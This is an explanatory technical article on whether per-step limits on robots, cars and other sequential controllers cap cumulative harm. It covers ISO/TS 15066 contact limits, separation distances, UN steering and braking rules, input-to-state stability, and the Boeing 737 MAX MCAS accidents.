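# Bounding the cumulative harm of chained actions in robots, vehicles and other sequential controllers

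## What a per-step limit is and how harm builds up over a plan

Robots, self-driving cars and autopilots are sequential controllers, which issue a long series of small commands, each based on the latest sensor readings. Engineers often make these machines safer by limiting every command, for example by capping a robot arm's speed or how quickly a car may turn its front wheels. The people who live and drive near the machines care about the total harm done by the whole series. Limits on each command can reduce that total but don't always cap it. A car can stay within every limit on its steering, throttle and brakes and still drive into a ditch. Researchers, mostly in robotics and control engineering, study when limits on single steps also cap the harm of a whole plan, and what engineers must add when they don't.

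### The control loop

A control step is one pass through the loop in which a machine reads its situation, decides what to do, and issues a command. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, reads its sensors, works out where it is, sets the speed of its wheels, and starts again. A car on a motorway does the same with more sensors, and its mistakes can do more harm. Both examples appear in *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of methods for keeping robots safe while they work. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, divides the car's work into sensing, planning and acting.

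Control steps are short. Autoware, an open-source software package for self-driving vehicles, specifies a period of 0.03 seconds for its main command message, */control/command/control_cmd*, or about 33 commands a second. Robot arms can run much faster, and Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* describes one that takes a new command 1,000 times a second. The machinery cannot respond to each command before the next arrives, and isn't meant to. Autoware's default settings assume that the steering starts to respond 0.24 seconds after a command, by which time the controller has sent about eight more. Each command is therefore one of many small adjustments with overlapping effects, and rarely corresponds to an action that a passenger would recognise, such as changing lane.

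The state is the set of quantities that, together with the next commands and disturbances, determine what happens next. For the vacuum, these include its position, heading and battery charge. They also include the cat's position, because Hsu and colleagues count the robot's surroundings as part of the state. For the car, they include the distance and speed of nearby vehicles. Disturbances are whatever the controller neither chooses nor predicts exactly, such as wind and worn motors. Hsu and colleagues also include errors in the engineers' model of the machine.

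A plan is a sequence of actions that the controller chooses to reach a goal. In a car, the plan may be a path with a speed at each point. Autoware's *Control component design* describes a module that turns such a path into single commands and a gate that filters those commands for abnormal values before they reach the vehicle. A run is the full sequence of states and actions that occurs when the controller carries out the plan. If a robot plans to clean the kitchen and return to its dock but hits a chair on the way, the collision is part of the run. The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which a guarantee should hold. It is often longer than the machine can look ahead, and Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot's mission usually outlasts its planning and prediction.

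*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which concerns language-model agents that write programs for a robot arm, counts a run as unsafe if it reaches an unsafe state at any step. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) describe labelling states as a good approximation that misses harm that comes from the sequence of states. Their example is a vehicle whose average speed over some stretch exceeds a limit. No single state shows this, so they label whole runs and parts of runs "safe" or "unsafe".

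These two views differ less than they seem to, because an engineer can add the running average to the state so that a single snapshot shows the violation. But the engineer has to anticipate the need for that average and for every other total that might matter. Cumulative harm is the harm of a whole run, including harm that no single action causes. A list of forbidden states covers it only to the extent that the states record the past.

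### What a limit on one step can restrict

A per-step limit is a bound that each action must satisfy regardless of the actions before and after it. It can restrict the size of a command, its rate of change, the state it leads to, or the probability that it causes harm.

The size of a command is the easiest thing to restrict. An Autoware vehicle replaces any command above the physical limit with the maximum, a method engineers call clamping. Other machines reject the command instead. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* sets a top speed of 3 metres a second for straight-line motion of the company's Research 3 arm, and a command above that aborts the movement.

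A limit on the rate of change compares a command with the one before it. Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate*, which filters every driving command before it reaches the vehicle, limits how fast the steering angle may change and limits jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. When commands are frequent, a limit that allows only a small change per command can still allow a large change in a fraction of a second. On the Franka arm, the torque (turning force) at each joint may change by at most 1,000 newton-metres a second, which is one newton-metre per command at 1,000 commands a second. The strongest joints can exert 87 newton-metres, so these joints can go from zero to full torque in 87 commands, or less than a tenth of a second.

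A limit on the state restricts where a command can take the machine. The crudest version is a forbidden region, such as the end of a joint's range. Franka Robotics improves on this by adding a speed limit that shrinks as the joint approaches that end. By the company's figures, the arm's first joint may turn at about 150 degrees a second through most of its range. The limit falls to about 26 degrees a second at six degrees from the end, and to zero at two degrees. The calculation allows for the distance the joint needs to slow down, so a check on the present command also accounts for the motion that shortly follows it.

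Unlike a steering angle, a probability can't be read directly from a command. Estimating it requires a model of the disturbances. A chance constraint requires that the probability of an unsafe event stay below a stated value, and Hsu and colleagues note that designers sometimes apply it to each step separately and sometimes to a whole horizon. Over a journey of many steps, a limit of one in a million per step allows much more risk than a limit of one in a million for the whole journey. They consider probabilistic guarantees reasonable for a robot vacuum, where rare failures may be tolerable, but are warier about cars, because the worst events on the road are also rare and a statistical assessment can miss them.

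### How a run can be worse than any of its steps

Small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose each command can turn a car's wheels by at most half a degree, too little for a passenger to notice. At 33 commands a second, the wheels can turn by more than 16 degrees in one second, which is more than enough to take the car out of its lane at motorway speed.

A cap on the steering angle itself would keep the angle from building up, but a small, constant angle within the cap would still carry the car off a straight road if the controller held it for long enough. Bounding one quantity often just moves the accumulation to the next, from angle to heading and from heading to position.

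An early action can also remove the last safe option. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a car approaching a traffic jam at high speed. Accelerating would not cause an immediate collision, but a few moments later the car would hit the stationary traffic however hard it braked.

A single step did the damage here, without any accumulation in the ordinary sense, and a check that tests only whether the car has hit anything yet will pass that step. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example: a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles an hour, has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe "butterfly effects", in which an innocent-looking action leads to an accident much later, and they regard these as the reason many sensible-sounding driving rules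 are so hard to verify. The usual remedy is a safe set, a set of states from which the controller can always choose an action that keeps the system in the set.

Small risks also add up when they are repeated. Suppose each step a robot vacuum cleaner takes has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking something. At ten steps a second, it completes a million steps in about 28 hours of cleaning, so its owner should expect roughly one breakage in that time.

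*TRACE* (2026) makes the corresponding argument about language models in long conversations. The chance of at least one unsafe reply is no greater than the sum of the chances at each turn, so tiny risks can grow into a large one. This sum is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that the risk actually grows. Proving that also requires a minimum chance of failure at each turn, even when all the earlier turns went well, and *TRACE* sketches this as a complementary argument. Whether a robot's steps have such a minimum is an empirical question. Two steps a thirtieth of a second apart take place in almost the same circumstances, so if the vacuum did not hit the vase on the last step, that may be good evidence that it won't on the next.

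Finally, two actions that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination. Suppose a kitchen robot puts a metal bowl of leftovers in the microwave to keep it out of the way. An hour later, someone asks it to warm up lunch, and it starts the microwave with the bowl still inside.

The bowl example comes from Bajcsy and Fisac. In their version, a chatbot suggests that a child take a bowl, and the child picks a metal one and puts it in the microwave. This is harder for the designer because the child takes the second action, so no limit on the machine's own commands would catch it at the moment of harm. The chatbot has to specify a microwave-safe bowl at the start. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied systems, recommends that planners consider an action's preconditions and whether the machine can reverse it. Checking preconditions would help with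 the bowl if the robot keeps a record of what is in the microwave, and checking reversibility would help with the traffic jam.

In practice, the four ways harm builds up mix. A delivery robot uses a little charge on every metre it travels, and these amounts add up. At some point on the way out, it no longer has enough charge to get home and has lost the option of turning back, even though no single metre was worse than the others.

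### Why engineers limit steps anyway

Engineers still check single steps instead of the whole plan partly because a per-step check is fast. Autoware's controller has 30 milliseconds per cycle and the Franka arm has 1 millisecond, and comparing a number with a bound fits easily into either. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robotics, stresses that detecting a danger prevents harm only if something can intervene in time. A check on each command runs at the last point before the motors, where it can still change the outcome.

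A step check also doesn't need a forecast of the entire run. As Hsu and colleagues observe, a robot cannot examine an endless sequence of future steps one by one. On a shared road, even a short forecast is incomplete, because other drivers make their own choices. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car surrounded by traffic, which cannot ensure that no other car will hit it. They say that a rule that required certainty about the future before each action would keep the car in the parking lot.

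Engineers probably value the check most because it works whatever planner produced the command. Autoware's gate receives commands from the planning software, a remote operator and the emergency handler, and applies the same final guard to whichever one it selects. Hobbs and colleagues make the general case for run time assurance, a separate mechanism that corrects a controller's unsafe commands during operation. The mechanism gets no harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to verify it again when they change that controller.

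Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that showing by test driving alone that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and that changing one line of the planning software would mean driving them all again. Mobileye published this while promoting its own rule-based safety model, but the arithmetic does not depend on that.

Engineers do not necessarily overstate what these limits do. Autoware describes its guard as a way to catch abnormal values, and adds that if the guard is often active, the control software probably needs tuning. This modest purpose does not include limiting the harm done over a journey.

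The central question is when a bound on each step gives a useful bound on the total. When harm is a plain sum, multiplying the per-step limit by the number of steps always gives some bound, but that number can be very large. An hour of driving at Autoware's rate contains nearly 119,000 commands, and an hour of work by the Franka arm contains 3.6 million. A harm that looks negligible in one step can be intolerable over that many, and tightening the per-step limit until the total is acceptable may leave a machine that barely moves. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot vacuum can avoid every collision by never moving, but that some customers would return it. When the harm comes from a lost option or a bad combination of steps, multiplication doesn't even give a valid bound, since each step may score zero right up to the crash.

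## Limiting the effect of a single robot or vehicle action

To limit the harm of a single action, engineers need a quantity that is related to injury and can be checked by the machine before it moves. For an industrial robot working beside a person, they use the force and pressure of a possible collision. For a car, regulators limit acceleration, jerk and braking, which are much less closely related to injury.

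### Contact limits for robots

Industrial robots traditionally work behind fences. *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), usually called ISO/TS 15066, is a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization for robots that share a workspace with people. It covers four arrangements. The robot can stop while a person is nearby, or the person can guide it by hand. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot keeps working but slows down or stops before anyone can reach it. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, as long as the contact stays below set limits.

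DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists these limits for 29 points on the body, and ISO/TS 15066 contains the same values. Some are below, in newtons (N) and newtons per square centimetre. A force of 140 N is about the weight of a 14-kilogram object.

| Body region | Force limit, clamped | Peak pressure limit, clamped | Limit for brief contact |
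|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 110–130 N/cm² | no higher value |
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | no higher value |
| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 N/cm² | twice the clamped value |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² | twice the clamped value |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 180–190 N/cm² | twice the clamped value |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | twice the clamped value |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 220–250 N/cm² | twice the clamped value |

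The robot has to respect both limits. The pressure limit protects against edges and corners, which concentrate a modest force on a small patch of skin. A tool edge that touches 0.6 square centimetres of forearm muscle reaches the limit of 180 N/cm² at 108 N, even if it spreads the force uniformly. The force limit protects against broad or padded parts, which can load the deeper tissue or knock someone over without high pressure at any point.

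Clamping means that the robot traps a body part against something, such as a bench, and keeps pressing. In a brief contact, the robot bumps into someone who is free to move away. ISO/TS 15066 sets the boundary between the two at half a second and allows at least double the force and pressure for brief contacts, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a sustained one. These higher limits don't apply to the head. DGUV wants designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot can't touch anyone's head or, if they can't fully ensure this, to make such contacts as rare as possible. Contact with the eyes or larynx is not allowed.

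### From a force limit to a speed limit

A force limit is hard to enforce during a collision because the force rises so fast. In the example below, it peaks about a hundredth of a second after the robot touches the skin. Engineers therefore convert the force limit into a maximum speed for the robot before contact.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the conversion step by step. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for the soft tissue. The robot has an effective mass *m*R and arrives at speed *v*. The body part has an effective mass *m*H and is at rest. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force on the tissue is greatest. Conservation of momentum gives the common speed, and from that the kinetic energy that has gone into the spring:

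$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* stores an energy of *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two energies equal, with *F* at its limit, gives the highest permitted speed:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\,\mu}}$$

Suppose a robot with 12 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load might bump into someone's forearm. The force limit is 160 N for clamping and twice that, 320 N, for brief contact. DGUV gives the lower arm a stiffness of 40 N per millimetre, or 40,000 N per metre, so the tissue may absorb at most 320² / (2 × 40,000) = 1.28 joules. ISO/TS 15066 gives the forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms and approximates the robot's as half the mass of its moving parts plus its full load, which is 8 kilograms here. The reduced mass is therefore 8 × 2 / (8 +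 2) = 1.6 kilograms, and the permitted speed is about 1.26 metres a second, a slow walking pace.

The safe speed depends heavily on whether the forearm can move. Zanella and colleagues note that for clamping, ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit but doesn't change the masses in the formula. In the example, this gives a force limit of 160 N and a speed of 0.63 metres a second. But a forearm braced against a bench can't recoil, so it behaves like a very large mass, and the reduced mass rises to the robot's full 8 kilograms. At 0.63 metres a second, the same model then predicts a peak force of 358 N, above even the limit for brief contact. To stay within 160 N, the robot would have to slow to 0.28 metres a second. Zanella and colleagues recommend this stricter formula wherever the person can't pull away.

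They also criticise ISO's approximation of the robot's mass. The mass that a person feels depends on the robot's posture and the direction of the blow, so the approximation can be too high, which makes the robot move more slowly than it needs to, or too low, which permits too high a speed.

### Keeping the robot at a distance

Speed and separation monitoring tries to prevent contact with a moving robot altogether. The robot must start to stop while it is still far enough away that it will be at rest before the person arrives. ISO/TS 15066 calculates this protective distance as a sum:

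$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The right-hand column below gives a made-up worked example. The robot moves towards the person at 1 metre a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds.

| Term | What it allows for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *S*h | how far the person moves before the robot has stopped | 0.64 m |
| *S*r | how far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m |
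| *S*s | how far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| *C* | how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| *Z*d | error in the measured position of the person | 0.05 m |
| *Z*r | error in the robot's own position | 0.01 m |

The total is 1.05 metres. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it has to assume they are approaching at 1.6 metres a second, which over 0.4 seconds gives the largest term in the sum. A slower robot travels less far before it stops and usually brakes in less time, so it can work closer to people.

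Unlike a force limit, this check accounts for several future steps, because it tests whether the robot can still stop in time if it starts braking now. Safe following distances for cars are based on the same reasoning. The drawback is that a robot that must stay a metre away from a moving person can't hand that person a part.

### What the 2025 standards took over

In February 2025 ISO published new editions of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, and moved most of ISO/TS 15066 (2016) into them. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it, including the functions it needs for work near people. It also divides robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions, and adds a test of the maximum force that a robot in the lower class can exert. Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the workpiece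 and the task, and contains most of the requirements moved from ISO/TS 15066.

ISO put the separation distance calculation in a normative annex, which anyone claiming to follow the standard must apply, and the contact limits in an informative annex, which offers guidance. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO carried these limits over unchanged from the 2016 specification, so the doubts about them also apply to the 2025 standard. The 2016 specification includes a note that ISO expects the values to change.

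The new editions of ISO 10218 no longer use the term "collaborative robot". They apply "collaborative" only to applications, because the same arm may be safe with one tool and dangerous with another. Part 2 gives the example that a small payload such as a hot metal bolt can do harm, while a large one such as a box of paper tissues can't. At a safety conference in 2016, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot-arm maker Universal Robots asked whether a force-limited robot that handles a knife is acceptable, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*.

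### Limits on how a vehicle moves

For cars, which have no equivalent of the bump permitted for robots, UN vehicle regulations limit how sharply an automated system may steer and brake. Many countries apply these regulations when they approve new models.

UN Regulation No. 79 covers steering, including systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver stays responsible. For passenger cars, it limits the sideways acceleration these systems may produce to 3 metres per second squared, a little under a third of gravity. It limits sideways jerk to 5 metres per second cubed, averaged over half a second. An automatic lane change may add no more than 1 metre per second squared to the sideways acceleration already caused by any bend in the road. The driver must be able to override the system by applying no more than 50 N to the steering wheel.

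A robot arm can usually stop as fast as its brakes allow, but a car that does so in traffic may be hit from behind. UN Regulation No. 157 limits braking by cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane until they hand back control. Any braking demand above 5 metres per second squared counts as an emergency manoeuvre, which the system may use only when a collision is imminent. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car stops itself and should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

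These caps keep the car's motion gentle enough for occupants and other drivers to cope with. The caps don't keep the car on the road, so both regulations also require the system to keep it within its lane markings, which is a limit on the car's state.

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a vote for June 2026 on global rules for automated driving in general. The drafts rely less on fixed limits on motion and more on the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

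### One contact or many

The robot limits come closer than the other rules to measuring the harm of a single action. But a worker on an assembly line might be bumped dozens of times in a shift, and if each bump is within the limit, the force check passes them all.

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz in which 100 healthy adults indicated when pressure on the skin became painful. DGUV describes three measurements at each of 29 points on the body. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the volunteers began to feel pain at a lower pressure. DGUV's institute for occupational safety drew the force limits from a review of 180 publications and set them below the level that causes even minor injury.

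Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, report a later series of experiments in Magdeburg, which the German accident insurers funded to refine the limits. For clamping, a supervisor turned a crank that pressed a rod against the volunteer, who pushed a switch to stop the force when it began to hurt. For brief contact, the supervisor let a pendulum swing into the body part, releasing it from a little higher each time until the volunteer said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense up before the blow.

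Each volunteer therefore received a series of impacts, but the researchers were looking for the first one that hurt. They did not measure the effect of repeating the same bearable impact fifty times. Behrens and Pliske acknowledge that earlier research gave no clear evidence that a series of brief impacts leaves the pain threshold unchanged. The earlier impacts may have affected the threshold they measured, and nobody can tell from the data by how much.

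Their results also cast doubt on the existing values for a single contact. They propose a pressure limit of 60 N/cm² for clamped forearm muscle, about a third of the current one, and 40 N/cm² instead of 140 for the abdomen. These proposals are based on only 11 people, compared with 100 in the Mainz study, and the forces measured in the two studies differed much less than the pressures. But Behrens and Pliske mention a 2019 South Korean study with similar results. They also found that doubling the force limit for brief contact often allows too much force. The measured ratio was 1.3 at the abdomen and 1.7 at the forearm, though it was above 2 at most points on the hand. Under their limit of 170 N for brief contact with forearm muscle, the robot in the worked example would have to slow from 1.26 to 0.67 metres a second.

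Other experiments found similar results for pain and more reassuring results for injury. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, volunteers began to feel pain below the ISO/TS 15066 limits but reached the most pain they could bear above those limits. Very few of those who reached that maximum had even minor bruising. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested impacts on 37 people and found that results varied considerably between studies because each used different contact conditions. A single contact at the current limit will probably cause pain in many people but injure few of them.

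Repeated contact has had much less attention. DGUV tells designers to keep contact to a minimum, but sets no maximum number of contacts per hour or shift. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft technical report on contact between people and moving machinery of all kinds, comes closest to setting one. Its limits are lower for contacts that may happen at any frequency than for contacts that may happen to the same person at most once a day.

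| Type of contact | At any frequency | At most once a day per person |
|---|---|---|
| Brief impact | 44 N and 56 N/cm² | 120 N and 150 N/cm² |
| Sustained or trapping contact | 22 N and 28 N/cm² | 43 N and 54 N/cm² |

These figures differ greatly from the current robot limits. ISO/TS 15066 allows a robot to clamp a hand at 190 to 300 N/cm² and states no limit on how often. The draft allows 28 N/cm² for a clamping contact that can recur freely. The forces are harder to compare, because the draft pairs them with a contact area of only 0.8 cm². As a rough illustration, a 44 N limit would hold the robot in the worked example to 0.17 m/s, and a 120 N limit would hold it to 0.47 m/s.

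The draft also has limits for rubbing, and these do account for accumulated exposure. A single sliding contact may load the skin sideways with up to 5 N/cm², but the limit falls to 2.5 N/cm² if a machine rubs the same place once a second for more than half an hour. This reduction can't simply be applied to impacts, because chafed skin and bruised muscle are different injuries.

The document is a technical report, which carries less weight than a standard, and ISO referred the final draft back to committee instead of publishing it. Its once-a-day rule is also rather coarse, because it puts a machine with two contacts a day in the same class as one with two thousand.

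### What a simple limit is good for

The main argument for the existing limits is that someone can check them. An inspector can clamp a device in the robot's path and let the robot run into it. The device has a spring to imitate the body part and sensors to measure force and pressure. If the readings are too high, the engineer lowers the speed, adds padding or changes the tool. DGUV recommends checking the installation every year and measuring again after repairs or changes to the program.

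The inspector also doesn't have to trust the software that plans the robot's movements. DGUV counts a speed or force limit in the measurement only if it is a designated safety function, built so that a single fault won't disable it. Any other limit must be switched off for the test, or the inspector must assume the worst case. A rule that depended on how often the robot had already hit a particular worker would require it to recognise that worker and keep a reliable count, and both functions would need the same level of assurance.

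Some manufacturers and researchers have considered the existing limits too strict. Demaitre (2016), in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research*, reported the view that stopping at the onset of pain would make robots too slow to be useful. Lowering the limits further for repeated contact would slow robots even more, and would achieve very little in applications where people rarely touch the robot.

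A force limit is the same for a knife as for a sponge, but ISO also requires a risk assessment of the whole application, which should account for the difference. During the assessment, the designer should also notice if a robot will bump into the same person all day. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the assessor's judgement. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022) reports that the specification's definitions of contact conflict, so two competent people can classify the same collision differently and arrive at different limits.

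The limits are also meant for working adults. ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. DGUV warns that the Mainz thresholds can't readily be transferred to sick people, and its guide doesn't cover household or medical robots. Using the limits for a home robot would mean applying them to children and frail people, whom nobody had tested.

The calculation also ends at the moment of greatest compression. In the worked example, the robot arrives with 6.4 joules of kinetic energy, of which 1.28 joules go into the tissue. With the remaining 5.12 joules, the robot and the forearm keep moving together at about 1 metre a second. If there is a hot surface or a second machine behind the forearm, hitting it may harm the person more than the permitted contact did. ISO's draft on machinery explicitly excludes injuries that follow the initial contact, such as those from a fall.

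The experiments support a limit on a single contact, but they provide no basis for estimating the harm of a whole shift by multiplying that limit by the number of contacts. Fifty permitted bumps might have a trivial effect, or they might badly bruise a person's arm. Until someone measures the cumulative effect, it is safer to treat a contact limit as protection against rare accidents and to redesign any task in which the robot routinely touches people.

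## Testing whether permitted steps can add up

To find out whether a per-step limit also caps the total, an engineer has to know how much of each step's effect remains when the next step begins. Fifty permitted bumps to a person's forearm do little lasting harm if the forearm recovers between bumps, but much more if it doesn't. The same is true of heat in a motor, error in a robot's position, and most other things that build up in small steps.

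### The fading-effect test

The simplest model has one quantity, *x*, which stands for the accumulated effect. Each command *u* adds to it, and a per-step limit *U* caps the size of the command:

$$x(k+1) = a\,x(k) + u(k), \qquad x(0) = 0, \qquad |u(k)| \le U$$

The number *a* is the fraction of the accumulated effect that remains from one step to the next. If a motor loses a tenth of its excess heat in each step, *a* is 0.9. If a robot on a level floor rolls a centimetre to the left, it stays there, so *a* is 1. For a pole balanced on its end, *a* is above 1, because a small lean makes the pole lean further.

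In the worst case, every command pushes the same way, as hard as the limit allows. The latest command then contributes *U*, the one before it *aU*, the one before that *a*²*U*, and so on back to the start:

$$|x(N)| \le U\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{N-1})$$

If *a* lies between 0 and 1, the total never exceeds *U*/(1−*a*), however long the run. At that level, the system loses as much in one step as the largest permitted command can add. If *a* is exactly 1, nothing fades, and the total can reach *N*·*U* after *N* steps. If *a* is above 1, the oldest commands contribute the most, and the total can grow exponentially. With *U* = 1, the worst cases are:

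| *a* | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Upper bound for any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | just under 10 | just under 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 170 | about 2.1 million | none |

After ten steps, the three systems still look much alike, so a short trial run is a poor way to tell them apart.

The bound for a fading effect can also be too large to help. With *a* = 0.999, the total can never exceed 1,000 times the per-step limit, but it can reach 632 times the limit in the first 1,000 steps, compared with 1,000 times if nothing faded. Controllers that run fast tend to have values of *a* close to 1, because little fades in a thousandth of a second. If an effect halves every second, the total can reach about 49 times the per-step limit at Autoware's rate of about 33 commands a second, and about 1,443 times at the Franka arm's 1,000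 commands a second. An engineer who speeds up a controller therefore has to shrink the limit on each command in proportion, or the total effect permitted becomes much larger.

All of these figures assume that the commands push in the same direction. If each command were +1 or −1 at random and *a* were 1, most of the pushes would cancel out, and the total after 1,000 steps would typically be about 32. Relying on this cancellation is often reasonable when errors are independent. But a sensor stuck at a wrong value produces errors that all point the same way, so the worst-case figures are realistic for that kind of fault.

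Growth is faster when one quantity that doesn't fade drives another that doesn't fade either. Suppose a cart starts at rest, each command can change its speed by at most one unit, and in each step it moves by its current speed. After 1,000 steps, its speed can reach 1,000 units, but it can be 499,500 units from where it started. Similarly, a car's steering angle changes its heading, which in turn affects its position.

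### Input-to-state stability

Real machines have many interacting quantities and seldom follow such a simple equation. The general property to look for is input-to-state stability, which the control theorist Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. A system has this property if the effect of its starting state dies away and the rest of its deviation stays within a bound that depends only on the largest single input.

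To state this precisely, let the system follow *x*(*k*+1) = *f*(*x*(*k*), *u*(*k*)), and let |*x*| measure its distance from its resting state. The system is input-to-state stable if there are functions β and γ such that, for every starting state, every bounded series of inputs and every step *k*,

$$|x(k)| \le \beta\big(|x(0)|,\,k\big) + \gamma\Big(\max_{j<k}|u(j)|\Big)$$

The function β bounds the effect of the starting state. It is larger for a worse start and shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. The function γ bounds the effect of the inputs. It is zero when there is no input and rises continuously with the size of the largest one. Because γ does not depend on the number of steps, a per-step limit on the input gives a limit on the state that holds for a run of any length.

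In the simple model with *a* between 0 and 1, β is *a*^*k*·|*x*(0)| and γ(*U*) is *U*/(1−*a*). When *a* = 1, no such γ exists, because a small constant input will carry *x* past any bound.

For a more complicated machine, engineers usually look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure of how far the system is from rest. They then show that this measure falls whenever it is large compared with the input. In the simple model, |*x*| can serve as this measure. Its change in one step is at most *U* − (1−*a*)|*x*|, so it falls whenever it is above *U*/(1−*a*).

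Input-to-state stability limits a system's state, but not necessarily the harm it does. A motor whose temperature settles at a safe level may still wear a little in every step, and wear doesn't fade, so the engineer has to apply the test to both. For wear and other irreversible damage, *a* is at least 1, and the usual remedy is to keep a running total and cap it.

### How MCAS accumulated

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, involved a limited command whose effect did not fade.

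An airliner's horizontal stabilizer is a small wing at the tail whose angle a motor can change. The pilot uses the control column to move the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabilizer. Pilots trim the aircraft by setting the stabilizer so that the nose stays where they want it without anyone pushing or pulling on the column. The stabilizer then stays at that angle by design, so *a* is 1 for trim.

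The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), this made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that turned the stabilizer to push the nose down in those conditions. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

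MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees per activation, with the amount depending on airspeed and angle of attack. It moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full activation took a little over nine seconds. The software added each movement to the stabilizer's existing position.

In normal use, the effect faded because MCAS turned the stabilizer back when the angle of attack fell below the threshold. But MCAS read the angle from the same sensor that had triggered it, so if that sensor was stuck at a high reading, MCAS did not turn the stabilizer back.

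A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing a switch also reset MCAS. If the measured angle of attack was still high five seconds later, MCAS activated again. A trim input of any length had this effect, so a pilot who corrected half a degree allowed MCAS to add another 2.5 degrees. If nobody had touched the switches, a stuck sensor would have caused only one activation.

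In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, used the preliminary accident reports to reconstruct Lion Air flight 610. The plane took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. After the crew retracted the flaps, the stabilizer moved nose-down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed the nose back up, but about five seconds after they finished, the stabilizer moved down again. They corrected that too, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting.

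After the crew retracted the flaps again, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation, but did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. Twenty full increments would total 50 degrees, far beyond the stabilizer's mechanical stops. For most of those six minutes, only the crew's use of the trim switches kept the total down.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft on its previous flight with the same fault. After several activations, the captain noticed that the aircraft kept trimming itself nose-down, and he switched off the electric trim with two cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

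On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59.2 degrees more than the right one. MCAS first activated for nine seconds, and the captain undid only part of the resulting movement. Five seconds after his correction, MCAS acted again. This time he undid all of the new movement, but part of the first remained. The crew then switched off the electric trim and had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder showed two brief trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had switched the electric trim back on. Five seconds later, MCAS acted for a third time and the nose began to drop.

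The Lion Air flight had more than ten times as many activations as the Ethiopian flight had before the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, so the count alone doesn't determine the danger. If a crew doesn't fully correct the effect of one activation, what remains is enough to make the next one worse.

### Why Boeing counted several activations as one

The JATR, a review by the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reports in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing considered repeated activation before the aircraft entered service. Boeing judged several erroneous activations to be no worse than one, reasoning that the crew would return the aircraft to a trimmed state after each. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) records a similar conclusion about activations in rapid succession.

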